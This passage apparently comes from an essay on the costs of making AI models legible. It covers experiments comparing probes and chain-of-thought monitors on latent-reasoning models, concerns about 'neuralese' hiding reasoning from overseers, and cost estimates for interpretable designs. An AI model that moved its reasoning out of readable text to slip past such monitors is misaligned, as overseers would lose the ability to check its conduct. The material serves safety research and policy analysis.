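In mathematics, latent reasoning gave most, but not all, of the benefit of written reasoning, and it took fewer steps. On the common-sense questions, it did better than written reasoning, but so did answering immediately without reasoning. With models of this size, a developer who insisted on written reasoning would lose more in time and money than in accuracy.

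The researchers then tested how much worse a monitor does without the text. They gave the models questions in which the user suggests an answer, and counted a model as relying on the suggestion if its answer changed to match. They trained each version further so that it would often rely on the suggestion. The suggested answers were correct, so a monitor couldn't just look for a suspicious mistake.

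A probe on the model's internal states at the answer was the most consistently good monitor, whether the model had reasoned in words, in hidden states or not at all. In mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning could do as well as the probe, because that reasoning didn't lead to the answer the model gave. Monitors trained on translations of the hidden steps closed the gap for latent models in mathematics but not on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well a monitor worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the type of reasoning.

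This is good news for anyone who has to monitor a latent model, but only up to a point. The probe needed many labelled cases of the fault, whereas somebody who reads written reasoning may notice a fault that nobody expected. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, describes this as an accidental safety benefit of reasoning in natural language, since people can look at the text and so can weaker AI models that they trust more. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in numbers instead of words.)

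Translating hidden steps into words may not restore that benefit. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) follows models through training and checks whether their answers still change when a necessary step in the reasoning changes. That responsiveness dropped when the reasoning became fully latent. If an answer no longer depends on the step that a translation describes, the translation will mislead an evaluator.

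This research topic became a public dispute after reports that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra to do more of its reasoning without text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI replied that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests a smaller change. Experiments on a model with 1 billion weights can't show how much performance a leading developer would lose by refusing such designs altogether, because the gain could be much larger in bigger models. A company that had measured the gain would have a commercial reason not to publish it.

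### How long a penalty lasts

One way to judge a penalty is to ask how long ordinary progress takes to cancel it. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If legibility multiplies the cost of running a model by some factor, the equivalent delay is:

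delay in months = 12 × log(factor) / log(13)

For a factor of 10, this gives 12 × 2.30 / 2.56, or about 11 months. A readable model would cost as much to run as an ordinary model of the same ability did 11 months earlier. The table includes other penalties and shows the results if costs fell only fourfold each year.

| Running cost multiplied by | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 4-fold a year |
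|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 40 months |
| 1,000 | 32 months | 60 months |

Waiting eleven months doesn't close the gap between the readable model and its rival. After a year both are 13 times cheaper, so the readable model still costs ten times as much. The calculation also assumes that readable models benefit fully from the same progress. Weight-sparse models might not, since part of that progress probably comes from chips and software that work best on dense blocks of numbers.

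The penalty for weight-sparse models applies to training as well as running costs, so matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Epoch AI's figure measures how quickly an existing level of ability becomes cheaper, not how long a readable model would need to reach the current best score. That score may not yet be available even at ten times the price.

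### Whether anyone would pay

A tenfold penalty is easy to justify for some uses. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 1 cent and a readable one 10 cents. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, the extra 9 cents are worth paying as long as legibility prevents at least one such error in about 11,000 answers. A hospital might accept that price, but somebody asking for a recipe wouldn't. The hospital could also spend the 9 cents on having an ordinary model check each answer nine times, which would be the better purchase if it prevented more errors.

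*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* points out that developers already accept some loss of capability when they train models to behave safely. On this view, a loss from making models readable is acceptable if the benefit justifies it. The essay suggests reducing the loss by keeping only the concepts most relevant to safety separate and letting the rest overlap, though developers would first have to know which concepts those are. It also warns that a model may satisfy a measure of readability without becoming any easier to understand. For example, a neuron that responds to exactly one meaningless kind of token would score perfectly. A developer could then accept the full loss of capability without any benefit.

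Competition makes it hard for developers to accept a penalty for legibility, even a worthwhile one. A developer with a three-month lead would fall level with its closest rival if legibility doubled its costs, and about eight months behind if costs rose tenfold. Customers who don't care about legibility would then move to the rival, making the less readable model the most widely used. Lessons from studying the readable model might still apply to others, but most of the AI in use would be no easier to inspect.

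Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to treat legibility as a requirement from the start of the design. They accept that the necessary constraints reduce a model's raw capacity, and they expect competing companies to resist transparency to protect their intellectual property. They hope that buyers and insurers can change developers' incentives. If an insurer charged less for a model whose decisions an auditor could trace, or a large customer refused to buy any other kind, that would partly compensate developers for the lost capacity. The paper also suggests outside audits and legal requirements as possible remedies. Under a legal requirement, developers wouldn't have to fear being undercut by others the law covers, though they could still be undercut by developers in countries without such a law.

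The cheaper measures face less of this pressure, because a company won't lose customers by running a probe that adds a tiny fraction to its costs. Reasoning in hidden states is a harder case, because it saves money on every answer and the first developer to make it work well would benefit immediately. Developers could agree to keep their models' reasoning in words, but they would have trouble checking whether others complied. Customers can't tell from an answer how much of the reasoning took place without text, so an outside inspector would need access to the model itself.
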